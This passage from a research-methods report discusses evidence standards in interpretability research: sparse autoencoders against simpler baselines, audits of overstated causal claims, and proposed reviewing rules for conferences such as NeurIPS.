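The causal evidence is good. Steering with the "unknown" latent made the smaller model refuse nearly every question about unfamiliar entities, and removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Ten random latents served as a null control. Steering also changed how much later heads attended to the name, which suggests a mechanism. Google DeepMind adds that the search that found these latents made no reference to refusing, which makes the result more convincing because many steering vectors could disrupt a model's habit of saying "I don't know".

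There is less evidence for other parts of the description. Steering with the "known" latent reduced refusals only slightly, so the evidence that these latents cause hallucination is weaker than the evidence that they cause refusal. The effects were also less pronounced in two larger models. A latent that tracks whether the model can recall facts would also be hard to distinguish from one that tracks how common a name is in the training text. Testing common names about which the model knows little would help distinguish the two.

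Ferrando and colleagues also make claims about methods. They found a latent associated with uncertainty and used it to predict which answers would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.732. This shows that the latent carries some information about coming errors. To show that it is a useful tool, they would need to compare it with other predictors, but they give no score in the main text for an ordinary probe or for the model's stated confidence. They also conclude that the same search can find latents for any other yes-or-no or continuous property, which results from four kinds of entity can't establish.

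Google DeepMind values the work mainly as evidence that SAEs are good at discovery. This is a claim about a tool, and the published experiment doesn't really test it, because the researchers had already thought to sort entities into known and unknown before the search began. The evidence for discovery is the project's history, in which the researchers stumbled on the latents while studying hallucination. A fair comparison would be to ask a language model for 50 guesses about what makes a model admit ignorance, then test each guess with a simple steering vector. Quite possibly, one of the guesses would be whether the model has heard of the name. If so, SAEs would deserve less credit for the discovery, but the finding itself would still hold.

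### Claims that a method discovers things

Discovery claims are the hardest to sort because they combine a finding about a network or dataset with credit to the method that produced it. "SAEs revealed that the model recognises names" is false if the model doesn't recognise names, and misleading if a method that takes less work would have revealed it too. So the claim needs splitting into one about the model and one about SAEs, and the one about SAEs needs a baseline.

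Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs are strong when a task's output is a concept, as in finding out what makes people click on a headline. In their account, SAEs have succeeded on such tasks but lost to simpler methods on tasks that start from a concept, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs or steering a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge.

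They offer a plausible explanation. An SAE's reconstruction contains no more information than the original activation, so an ordinary probe has the advantage when the concept is known. But an SAE can list candidate concepts, which a probe can't do. Mistakes also do less harm in discovery. Suppose a latent for protests is active on only half of the headlines about protests. It would make a poor detector, but it could still lead a researcher to suspect that protest headlines attract readers. The researcher could then label the headlines properly and check.

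The evidence for the distinction was fairly thin in 2025. Peng and colleagues discuss two main successes. The first is a study by the same five researchers, in which SAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses about texts than prompting a language model, topic models or counting short phrases did. Raters also found the SAE hypotheses more helpful. The second is Anthropic's finding that a model writing a couplet represents "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it starts the second line. Interventions confirmed that finding, but they provide little evidence about whether another method would have found it.

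The obvious baselines for discovery are to cluster the data and describe the clusters, or to have a language model read it and propose hypotheses. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) compared SAEs with both. The researchers passed texts through one "reader" model and recorded which latents were active, using the latents as thousands of labels. In a comparison of several chatbots' answers, the SAE hypotheses identified larger differences than the language-model hypotheses, at one-eighth to one-half of the cost. One finding was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models.

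They also planted odd correlations in a collection of 1,000 texts, such as a few Croatian texts with lots of emojis. The SAE method recovered them, while a language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order. This is the best evidence that SAEs have an advantage at discovery, because the right answer was known and the SAE method was compared with a strong alternative.

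Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, got a less favourable result. Their baseline had a language model describe the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts, then clustered the descriptions and summarised each cluster. They tested the resulting hypotheses on 500 new prompts, separately measuring frequency $f$, the share of prompts on which a hypothesis applies, and accuracy $a$, the share of those on which it points to the right model. The baseline and the SAE method scored about equally on both measures, and other language models rated their hypotheses about equally interesting.

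Measuring $f$ and $a$ separately matters because Jiang and colleagues' measure, the difference in how often two models show a behaviour, combines them. If every case where the hypothesis applies favours one model or the other, the difference is

$$f(2a - 1).$$

A hypothesis that applies to 5% of prompts and is always right gets the same score, 0.05, as one that applies to every prompt and is right 52.5% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss.

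The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Jiang and colleagues found that SAE hypotheses had the clearest quality advantage when comparing one model with many others, while Kempf and colleagues compared models in pairs. The cost advantage also grows with the number of models, because researchers can reuse the latents but have to run a language model again for every comparison. Nanda is an author of both papers, so this isn't a dispute between opposing research groups. Together, they suggest that SAEs can be cheaper and more reliable for large comparisons and rare correlations, but have no general advantage at finding differences between two models.

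Counting good hypotheses doesn't show what a method has missed, so Kempf and colleagues included two models with planted changes. Both methods detected that one model gave harmful advice, but only the language-model baseline detected that its answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. Neither detected that the other model answered as if its users were women. This assumption was never explicit in its answers, so a method that reads only text had little chance of finding it, and access to the model's own activations might have helped.

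Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, tested discovery from activations by giving a language model a searchable database of 26 million activations, each stored with the text around it. To interpret a new activation, the model looks up similar ones and guesses what their texts have in common. It then subtracts the direction for that shared content from the activation and searches again with what is left. On bill summaries and Wikipedia passages, the resulting lists of guesses covered 1.9 times as much of the main content as an SAE's lists and 1.6 times as much as those from a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations.

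This is a striking result for a method that involves no training, but the comparison wasn't quite even. The database at first contained too few legal texts to be useful on the bills, so the researchers added some, while the SAE got no similar help. Being easy to extend is an advantage in a tool, but the added texts make the result weaker evidence about what SAEs can find in general. The task is also only a stand-in for discovery, since anyone can learn a bill's main topics by reading it. A discovery like the entity latents would matter more, because it concerns how the model works and isn't written in the text. None of these three comparisons tests SAEs on discoveries of that kind.

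### Exploratory and focused projects

Google DeepMind separates how a project is guided from what it contributes. A project is exploratory if curiosity guides the researchers' decisions along the way, and focused if a task they chose at the start does. Its contribution is understanding or a method, depending on what they have at the end. All four combinations occur, so discovery is not always exploratory work, and being exploratory does not by itself excuse a project from baselines.

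| | Ends in a description | Ends in a method |
|---|---|---|
| Focused | Finding out why a particular model misbehaves | Stopping a model from learning a misleading cue during fine-tuning |
| Exploratory | Asking what the "Assistant" character is inside a chatbot | Trawling through training transcripts to learn how to find odd behaviour |

The project on misleading cues shows that focused work can involve a lot of exploration. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang fixed their task at the outset. They had to keep a model from learning a cue that appears in every training example, without changing the data. Several methods failed before they found that ablating the directions for unwanted concepts worked.

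Knowing how a project began helps readers judge whether its researchers chose their tests after seeing the results, but it doesn't change which test a claim needs. SHIFT would have needed the comparison with deleting words whether its inventors had planned the method from the start or found it by chance while looking at circuits.

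## How a descriptive framing protects a weak tool claim

Descriptive claims can reasonably be made without a task baseline. But some papers also claim that a tool is useful, and researchers may present the whole paper, without any dishonesty, as an attempt to understand a network. If reviewers then judge everything in it by the descriptive standard, nobody checks whether the tool is useful, though readers may still come away believing that it is.

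### Usefulness asserted in the introduction

In a hypothetical example, researchers begin a paper by saying that companies need to catch deceptive models. They then describe a circuit that a small model uses to compare dates, and conclude that their work is a step towards catching deception. The circuit may be real and the evidence for it good, but the researchers never tried to catch a deceptive model. If a reviewer asks how accurately their method detects deception, they can answer that the paper isn't about detection.

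*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, reports that many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms leads directly to a safer model. The survey calls this assumption "largely untested".

The closest thing to a count comes from explainable AI, an overlapping field that tries to give people reasons for a model's outputs. Calling a method explainable is largely a tool claim, because it implies that the method helps people understand the model. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject and could confirm a test with people in only 128 (0.7%). The true share is probably higher, because they searched only titles and abstracts for such tests.

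Their narrower, more informative count covers 237 relevant papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". In 109 of these (46%), the researchers had not tested their method on people. Some argued that it was explainable by design, and others had only compared its output with human labels. Some of the tests that did take place were weak, because the researchers only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the method was explainable.

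### Comparison with other interpretability methods only

Suppose researchers develop a new kind of SAE and show that its latents steer a model 30% better than those of older SAEs. This is the right comparison if they claim only to have improved on older SAEs, but if they also recommend steering with the new latents, they need to compare them with the methods people would otherwise use, such as prompting. On AxBench, a 30% improvement would raise an SAE's score from 0.165 to about 0.21, while prompting scored 0.894.

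A descriptive framing makes it look natural to leave out a comparison with prompting, which seems out of place in a paper about how networks represent concepts. Orgad and colleagues call this habit "grading on a curve". They point out that researchers in mainstream machine learning have to show gains on established benchmarks, while interpretability researchers face no such requirement. Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, a paper inspired by a practical use should have a use case that arises from the existing needs of people outside the research community. A comparison limited to interpretability methods is unlikely to reflect such a need, because outside users rarely care what kind of method solves their problem.

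### Retreating to understanding after a loss

A team might build a jailbreak detector from SAE latents and find that an ordinary probe does better. The team then changes the paper's title to "How language models represent jailbreaks" and moves the detector to an appendix. Withdrawing the tool claim and publishing the description is fine if the description has its own evidence. But the team misleads readers if it leaves out that the probe did better, or still presents better detection as a benefit of the work.

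The harm is greatest when many teams omit unfavorable comparisons. Suppose 100 teams each compare a tool with a simpler method. In 20 cases the tool does better, and the team publishes the comparison. Of the 80 teams whose tool does worse, 60 publish a descriptive paper that omits the comparison, and 20 publish nothing. Readers then find 20 comparisons, all favoring the tool, although the tool did better in only 20% of the comparisons that were run.

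Analogies with basic science make this retreat easier. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman recalls a talk in which the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compared the field to the discovery of the microscope, and thinks this kind of comparison has caught on. Someone who thinks of SAEs as a microscope can dismiss any benchmark loss as irrelevant. Hullman also argues that calls for pragmatic research won't clarify what works until people formalise what they mean by a "concrete task". As long as the term is vague, researchers can decide whether a task counted after seeing the result.

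When Google DeepMind changed its mind about SAEs, the team published the negative results and cut back the research, so the change mostly wasn't such a retreat, although it resembles one. Its position is still weak where it holds that SAEs are good for discovery, because that is a tool claim with mixed support.

Lin and Liu propose a rule with the same loophole. It would require researchers to disclose the assumptions behind causal claims, but Lin and Liu acknowledge that papers making no causal claims can avoid it "by framing claims descriptively". They use "descriptively" in a narrower sense than this report does, but the incentive is the same in both cases. If the standard depends on how researchers label a paper, they have a reason to choose the label with the weaker requirements.

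### A few chosen cases

A researcher tries a method on 20 inputs and prints the three best results. If the method works on only 20% of inputs, the chance of finding at least three successes is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{20-k} \approx 79\%.$$

A method that fails most of the time will usually still produce enough successes for a good figure. A descriptive framing hides this weakness because case studies are a normal way to present a finding. One well-tested case can show that a mechanism exists, but it is very weak evidence of how often a tool works.

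In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) demonstrate the problem using models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. Each protein tends to bind at a short pattern called a motif. For five proteins, they applied five interpretability methods that score every position in a DNA sequence by its importance to the model's prediction. They measured how much the highest-scoring stretch overlapped with the known motif, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

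With one of the three models that Zhou and colleagues tested, every method had a median overlap above 0.5 for CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive motif. For SP1 and TBP, most overlaps were close to zero. They show one sequence where the importance scores peak exactly on the motif and another where they peak outside it. A paper that showed only the first sequence would look convincing, even though failures were far more common than successes for most of the proteins.

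A method could describe the model accurately and still show low overlap with the motif, because the model might predict binding from the overall mix of DNA letters. Accurate or not, such an explanation wouldn't help a biologist find binding sites. But a separate test, which masked the highest-scoring positions first, suggested that for SP1 and TBP the methods hadn't reliably found what the model relied on either.

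### Practical success as evidence of mechanism

A tool's success can also protect a weak description by making it seem proven. Joshi and colleagues give an anonymous example from a paper in which researchers changed a model's factual answers by editing its weights, and wrote that the model "stores" facts in the edited components. But Hase and colleagues found that an edit can succeed in layers where causal tracing shows little sign of the fact.

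*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes a similar point about attention heads. It argues that researchers need interventions designed to test a head's role before they can justify giving it a meaningful one, such as "the head that compares the numbers". This holds even if the head matters to the model's behaviour, a probe can read information from it, and researchers can reverse the effect of ablating it.

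This is harder to notice than an untested tool claim because the paper contains a real practical result. A reader who has seen the edits work is unlikely to ask for a null control.

### How common overstatement is

There is no direct count of interpretability papers with untested tool claims. The available studies measure related things, and the most detailed is a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and checked whether the wording was stronger than the method could support. To do this, they placed both the method and the wording on the causal ladder, with association as rung 1, intervention as rung 2 and counterfactual as rung 3, and calculated

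$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{claim rung} - \text{method rung}).$$

Ablation is on rung 2, for example, and words such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" are on rung 3. A researcher who ablates some heads and claims to have found "the circuit" therefore has a gap of 1 between evidence and claim.

Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. In 12 of these, the gap depended only on a conventional verb or the word "the". Excluding those 12 lowers the rate to 47%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

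| Type of paper | Number of papers | Mean share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 0.64 |
| Locating knowledge | 3 | 0.50 |
| Other | 19 | 0.47 |
| Evaluation and benchmarks | 5 | 0.45 |
| Applied | 7 | 0.35 |

The groups are small. If one applied paper went from no gaps to a gap in every claim, the mean for applied papers would rise by 0.14.

Language models also did most of the classification. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main results under human oversight, and a check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections to 16% of those claims, mostly about where in the paper a claim appeared. When seven models classified all the claims from the same instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 42% this time. "Roughly half" is a fair summary, but the true figure could easily be a third or two-thirds, depending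 on how one interprets the wording.

Even Joshi and colleagues classify "encodes", one of the main words, in two ways. Their coding instructions put it on the top rung, but their checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, the lowest rung. A researcher who followed the checklist and wrote, based on a probe, that a model encodes a property would have a gap of 2 in the pilot study.

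Joshi and colleagues insist that their study doesn't show that the findings are unreliable. One paper they use to illustrate inflated wording had results that several groups had replicated. They also counted hedged phrases such as "may encode" as unhedged, to measure what a hurried reader might take away.

More importantly, the study measures causal wording, and a tool claim can be badly overstated without any causal words. Joshi and colleagues present Kramár and colleagues' paper on Google's probes as a good example of careful language, because it reports how well the probes perform and avoids words like "encodes". But Kramár and colleagues also state that a probe outperformed every language model, which their own results don't support. The lower rate for applied papers therefore isn't evidence that their tool claims are sounder.

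Lin and Liu also audited causal claims. Of the ten papers in their first sample, eight fully or partly treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support, and the other two were critiques of existing methods. Two people independently coded the claims in a second sample of 30 papers. They found that 19 papers did the same under a strict rule for settling disagreements, and 26 did under a looser one. The coders' agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.43).

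Lin and Liu rely most on the finding that none of the 30 papers has a section on identification assumptions. But the coders had only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they were very unlikely to find one. The first audit looked at the main text, so its result is better evidence despite its small sample.

Two smaller counts are closer to the question of usefulness. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. This figure is sensitive to how many people read each paper. If three reviewers read each paper and each independently flagged 8% of papers, the total would be about 22%. On the other hand, people who submit to such a workshop presumably try harder than most to be useful, so the rate for the whole field could well be higher.

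The other count is mainly of historical interest. In 2023 Casper looked up every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021 with "interpretability" in its title. He found four and judged that none connected its evaluation to anything of practical value. The sample is very small, and he applied an engineer's standard to every paper, including any that made only descriptive claims.

For a much larger survey of genomics, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. In 86% of them, the researchers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the result, most reported between one and three successes, and only 2.81% tested an explanation in the laboratory. One author checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model's output 98% of the time.

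These percentages can't be compared with those from the pilot study, because Zhou and colleagues recorded what researchers did rather than how strongly they worded their claims. The search terms were also broad, including "attention mechanism" and "feature importance", so many of the papers are probably about prediction and include an explanation only as an extra. Still, the survey suggests that relying on a few good examples is common wherever people apply these methods, not only in research on language models.

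### When a motive becomes a claim

Researchers are entitled to explain why they chose a topic, and the reason is often a distant goal. The NeurIPS (2026) paper checklist allows aspirational goals as motivation, as long as it is clear that the paper doesn't attain them. New methods also often perform worse than existing ones at first, and a descriptive finding may become useful only later, as in Potts's example of induction heads. A strict demand for immediate usefulness could have discouraged the original work on induction heads.

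*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post from 2026, raises a more serious objection to having two standards. It argues that in practice scores for usefulness displace scores for understanding ("the metric one eats the other"). Interpretability methods have overhead that black-box methods don't, it argues, and work survives if it wins the comparison, whether or not anyone understood anything. This may be right about how reviewers and funders behave. That is a reason to stop demanding task baselines from purely descriptive papers, but a paper that recommends a tool still needs them.

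Anyone who defends a method as still young should also say what progress they expect and by when, so that others can check the defence. If the method loses only because it is new, the gap should shrink as researchers improve it.

A motive, such as "Companies need to detect deception", is a reason to study a topic, and it would still hold if every experiment in the paper had failed. "These latents give companies a way to detect deception" is a claim, because it would be false if the latents didn't work. "These latents could help to detect deception" is harmless as an openly untested suggestion for future work, but it becomes a claim once the researchers list it among their contributions or use it to argue that people should adopt the method.

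In the invented paper about comparing dates, the opening remark about deceptive models is therefore a motive, but the conclusion that the work is a step towards catching deception is a claim, because the circuit might have nothing to do with deception. If the researchers wrote that they don't know whether the circuit is related to deception, the paper would contain only a motive and a description, and they wouldn't need a task baseline.

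## Rules that authors, reviewers and conferences can apply

Most of the proposed rules start with authors, because they know best whether a sentence is only their motive or a claim they want readers to believe. Reviewers need rules they can check quickly. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for research on language processing, sometimes receives more good-faith papers than it can handle, and its organisers are considering a limit on submissions, according to *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). A rule that makes each reviewer reconstruct a paper's whole argument will probably fail, even if it is sensible.

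### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu would require authors who make a causal claim to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. Name the identification strategy, meaning the reason why the experiment supports this explanation and not a rival.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
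5. Discuss what is left of the conclusions if the key assumptions fail.

The short version of their rule asks authors to stress only one core assumption, which is probably a more realistic minimum.

SAEs illustrate the last two steps. A researcher who says that a latent is one of the model's own concepts assumes that the SAE found the model's real units, rather than one of many possible ways to divide up its activations. The researcher can test this by training a second SAE of a different size on the same model. Lin and Liu cite such an experiment by Leask and colleagues, in which about a third of the larger SAE's latents were missing from the smaller one. After such a result, the researcher could still say that steering with the latent changes the model's behaviour, but would have much less reason to call it a basic unit of the model's computation.

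A reviewer can see at once whether the numbered section exists. Without one, even trained readers disagree about how fully a paper discloses its assumptions. The two coders in Lin and Liu's audit of 30 papers had low agreement on this (kappa 0.26).

Authors could easily game the rule by pasting the same assumptions into every paper. Lin and Liu supply templates for four kinds of method, which save work but also make copying easier. They want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones. A reviewer could ask the authors which result would have made them withdraw the claim, and treat the assumptions as boilerplate if they can't name one.

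Authors can avoid the rule on causal claims by leaving out causal words, which does no harm if they also drop the causal conclusion. But the rule doesn't cover claims about usefulness, such as "our probe catches more lies", so those still need a task baseline.

### Matching the words to the method

The checklist from Joshi and colleagues has seven items, and authors can fill it in for one claim in a few minutes. They write down what they measured, which rung of the causal ladder their method reaches, and which rung their wording requires. If the wording requires a higher rung, they add an experiment or choose a weaker verb. They then list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the result applies. In Joshi and colleagues' examples, a probe for plural subjects might be responding to token length, and a result about English grammar in GPT-2 small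 doesn't extend to other languages or larger models.

Authors can write that a property "is decodable from" a layer if they have only probe results, and that a component "causally affects" or "mediates" the output if they have ablated it. Weaker verbs are usually easy to find. Joshi and colleagues criticise one paper for saying that a model "stores" facts, but elsewhere the same paper says only that components mediate the model's factual predictions.

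Reviewers can compare the method's rung with the claim's rung, but they should expect disagreement about the claim's rung. In the pilot study, all seven language models agreed on the method's rung for 70% of the claims, but on the claim's rung for only 34%. A reviewer who objects to a verb should therefore quote the sentence and suggest a replacement, rather than treat the verb as grounds for rejection. Joshi and colleagues say they don't want the checklist to discourage exploratory work or make publication harder.

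Authors could also have a language model make a first pass at classifying their claims before they submit. The study's 1,468 classifications cost about $139, or roughly 9 cents per claim. At the study's average of 3.7 claims per paper, that is about 35 cents per paper.

Authors can game this checklist by softening a claim in the results but leaving the strong version in the title. They can also name a far-fetched alternative explanation and omit the plausible one. Reviewers should therefore start with the title and abstract, and propose the most plausible alternative themselves if the authors haven't.

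### Saying who should do what

Orgad and colleagues wrote their checklist for work meant to be useful. Authors should name the problem they eventually want to solve, who would act on the findings, and what those people should do. They should try the action themselves where possible, test it on large models and realistic data, and compare the outcome with standard baselines. They should also check whether the action works on other models and whether it damages unrelated abilities.

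Orgad and colleagues use their two scales, concreteness and validation, to describe three combinations. Exploratory work is low on both, precise but untried advice is high only on concreteness, and a tested method with full instructions is high on both. The fourth combination, a well-tested but vague recommendation, hardly makes sense, because researchers can't test an action until someone has specified it.

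Naming the audience helps to determine the right baseline. An engineer who deploys a model can rewrite its prompt, so a steering method for engineers should be compared with prompting. A doctor who receives the model's diagnosis can only trust it or override it, so the right comparison is between the decisions doctors make with and without the explanation. Orgad and colleagues note that explanations don't reliably improve such decisions.

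Authors could gain credit for being practical by writing detailed instructions that nobody has followed. Reviewers can prevent this by reporting the two scales separately. They should also apply the checklist only to claims about usefulness. Otherwise a careful description with no recommendation would score badly on criteria that don't apply to it.

### A trigger for the task baseline

None of these rules requires a task baseline whenever authors promise a practical benefit in an otherwise descriptive paper. The following rule is a synthesis and does not appear in any of the published checklists. If authors state that a method or finding is useful for a task outside interpretability, they must either compare it with the best simpler way of doing that task or rewrite the statement as an untested hope.

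Authors should apply the rule to the title, abstract, list of contributions and conclusion. For each sentence it covers, they should point to the experiment that makes the required comparison. Reviewers should look for sentences the authors missed and check that the baseline is serious. The examples below are invented.

| Sentence | Comparison it needs | Rewrite if there is no comparison |
|---|---|---|
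| "Our latents let companies detect jailbreaks." | An ordinary probe and a prompted language model, on the same prompts | "These latents are active on many jailbreaks. We have not tested them as a detector." |
| "Steering is a good way to make models honest." | An instruction to be honest, examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning | "Steering reduced false answers compared with the unsteered model." |
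| "Our probe makes monitoring affordable." | The accuracy and cost of a small language model that does the same job | "Our probe needs little computation. We have not compared it with other monitors." |
| "This circuit will help regulators to audit models." | An audit that uses only the model's behaviour | "We hope that auditors can use such circuits, but nobody has tried." |

Authors who believe that no simpler method can do the task should try the closest candidate and show how it fails, or explain why trying it would be pointless. Not knowing of an alternative is weak support for a tool, as the case of SHIFT and word deletion showed.

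Authors can most easily avoid the rule by replacing "detects" with "could help to detect". The rule should still apply if the softened sentence is in the list of contributions. Authors might also test their latents only on jailbreaks, never mention detection, and leave readers to infer that the latents would work as a detector. In that case, a reviewer can ask for one sentence saying that nobody has tested them for this use. Conference reviewers can do little about authors who make the claim in a blog post instead.

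Conferences could enforce the rule through area chairs, who oversee the reviewers. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a pilot in which area chairs write a first assessment before authors respond, and that assessment could list the sentences that need a baseline. In 2026, authors in the conference's Evaluations and Datasets track had from 22 to 27 July to respond, which may be too short for a new experiment but is plenty of time to rewrite a sentence. A paper would then fail under this rule only if its authors kept a claim they hadn't tested.

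### Contribution types at NeurIPS

NeurIPS (2026) asked authors submitting to its 2026 main track to choose one of five contribution types. Reviewers use the same form for every paper but interpret its criteria differently for each type. The middle column of the table below summarises the reviewer guidelines, and the last column is a guess at where interpretability papers would go.

| Type | What reviewers look for | Interpretability paper that might fit |
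|---|---|---|
| General | Sound work with well-supported claims | A circuit in a language model |
| Theory | Correct proofs and appropriate assumptions | A proof of when researchers can recover a network's concepts |
| Use-Inspired | A real need outside the research community, and a design that suits it | A probe that a company needs to screen requests |
| Concept and Feasibility | A highly novel idea, too broad to validate fully in one paper | A new way to build networks that people can understand |
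| Negative Results | A surprising failure that matters, with an analysis behind it | A study showing that SAEs don't improve probes |

The NeurIPS guidelines already set different baseline standards for different types of paper. A theory paper needs no experiments, and a new algorithm in it doesn't have to outperform existing methods. A new method in a Use-Inspired paper should be compared with baseline machine-learning methods and with any commonly used approach from outside machine learning. For a probe that screens requests for help with cyberattacks, the approaches from outside machine learning might include a list of suspicious keywords.

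A circuit paper belongs in the General type at NeurIPS, because no type exists for descriptive analysis. NeurIPS puts the paper on "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that train well by themselves, in General because its contributions are experimental, although the topic is close to theory. The NeurIPS call for papers encourages in-depth analysis of existing methods that gives new insight into their limits or behaviour. But reviewers of a General paper see two questions: whether it handles a difficult task better than earlier work, and whether it demonstrably advances understanding. A circuit paper should need a good answer only to the second. The guidelines don't include this rule, so reviewers have to use their own judgement.

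Probe papers could fall into different NeurIPS categories. A probe built for a company's real monitoring problem fits Use-Inspired, while a new kind of probe tested on standard datasets fits General. The image-segmentation model that NeurIPS uses as an example also fits General, because its developers didn't evaluate it for a particular use. Two probe papers could therefore make the same claim about usefulness but face different demands for baselines.

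Mixed papers are the most awkward, since authors must choose one type and may not submit the same paper under two. *Sparse Feature Circuits* would probably do badly as a Use-Inspired paper. Reviewers should object to artificial use cases, and Marks and his colleagues put the gender cue into the data themselves. General is the safer choice. According to the NeurIPS handbook, authors should pick it when no other type seems quite right.

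Nobody can change a paper's type after submission. A team therefore can't relabel a Use-Inspired paper in the same round after learning that reviewers want a comparison with prompting, though it can relabel the paper for the next conference. Because the type is fixed, reviewers also have no obvious way to handle a stray claim of usefulness in a theory paper.

The Evaluations and Datasets track is more flexible, which suits mixed papers better. NeurIPS tells the track's reviewers to treat a paper's type as a guide to its main framing, not as "a rigid label", and to consider its claims about evaluation whatever the type. The main track could add a similar instruction about claims of usefulness. Papers like AxBench and AuditBench seem to belong in the Evaluations and Datasets track, where a benchmark paper doesn't have to beat a baseline itself.

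There seems to be no public report yet on how many authors chose each type or whether reviewers applied different standards. NeurIPS sent out its decisions only in September 2026, so nobody outside the conference can say whether the types helped descriptive papers.

### Two other models for conferences

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with open peer review, asks reviewers whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of its readers would be interested in the findings. This is close to a claim-by-claim standard. TMLR doesn't require a new record on a benchmark, and authors whose evidence is too weak can collect more or make weaker claims. TMLR papers can also reach a conference audience. NeurIPS selected 64 of them for presentation at its 2026 meeting.

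TMLR's test doesn't say which evidence a particular claim needs, so a reviewer who doesn't think of prompting as an alternative may accept a comparison between two SAEs as convincing evidence that one of them is a good way to steer. The trigger rule would make the test more specific without changing its principle.

ACL Rolling Review also asks authors for their type of contribution, and its options have included model analysis and interpretability, a category NeurIPS lacks. Authors can select more than one type for a mixed paper. ACL Rolling Review also warns reviewers against rejecting papers just because their results don't surpass the state of the art.

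That warning protects descriptive papers, and it should also protect honest reports of tools that do worse than the alternatives. But authors could misuse it to avoid a comparison. A new probe that loses to a language model may still be worth publishing, perhaps because it needs less compute or shows where such probes fail. Readers need to see the loss to judge that, so reviewers should ask for the comparison even when they don't require the method to win.

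### Checking claims after publication

Peer review usually ends when a journal or conference accepts a paper, but better baselines and failed replications may appear years later. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform for continuous review. The proposal was motivated by two peer-reviewed papers with conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made direct comparison impossible.

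On the platform, researchers could post replications, criticisms, negative results and unfinished experiments that don't amount to a paper, and others could continue the experiments. Users could also propose a guideline, such as a test that every circuit should pass, and debate it on a page that links to the evidence. If experts found the guideline useful, professional auditors might adopt it.

The proposal would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the system would mark the claims that depend on it as dubious and alert anyone following them. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace these connections and estimate how likely each claim is to be true, with people checking the results. The record of dependencies seems more useful than the estimates, because a figure like "73% likely" would look precise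 but depend on how somebody had weighted the evidence.

Such a record would suit claims about tools particularly well. Someone could have attached the result about deleting gendered words to the claim that SHIFT is useful and left the claims about circuits unchanged. However, the main guidelines that Lan and colleagues offer as examples cover null controls, causal tests, cherry-picked cases and performance on varied data. None requires a comparison with a simpler method, so the platform would need to add that requirement.

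Researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, so the platform would give them public portfolios of their reviews and partial contributions. The portfolios would encourage researchers to take part, but also to post many shallow reviews. Friends could endorse one another's claims, and anonymous rivals could attack them. Lan and colleagues want to include verified experts, who would help only if they were willing to spend time on the platform.

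Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no users yet. Interpretability researchers already discuss papers on forums and chat servers, and few will move to a new site unless it is better. Conferences could start more modestly by letting authors and readers attach later results to a published paper, with a note on which claim each result affects.

### Objections to the rules

One objection to measurable tests is that they may crowd out understanding, because only work that improves a score survives. The score may also become a worse guide to the real goal as researchers optimise for it.

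The trigger rule answers part of this objection, because a paper that doesn't claim usefulness needs no task score. If a paper does report a task score, reviewers should use it only to judge the claim it tests. But rules can't make reviewers value a good description, and if they don't value it, separate verdicts won't stop them from rejecting the paper. Tests of descriptions have a similar problem, since researchers can tune a circuit for faithfulness just as they can tune a detector for accuracy.

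A second worry is that demands for baselines will deter exploratory work. A student who notices something odd in a small model may not have the time or computing budget to fine-tune three baselines. Under the trigger rule, the student can simply write "we have not tested this as a tool" instead. Lan and colleagues respond similarly to the complaint that standards stifle creativity. They propose keeping requirements minimal and dropping any that the evidence doesn't justify.

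Reviewers may prefer papers that promise practical benefits, so an author who honestly removes the promise could lose out to one who keeps it. The rule is fair only if reviewers apply it to everyone and don't punish authors for removing the promise. As a precedent, NeurIPS tells reviewers in its Evaluations and Datasets track that authors should generally be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations.

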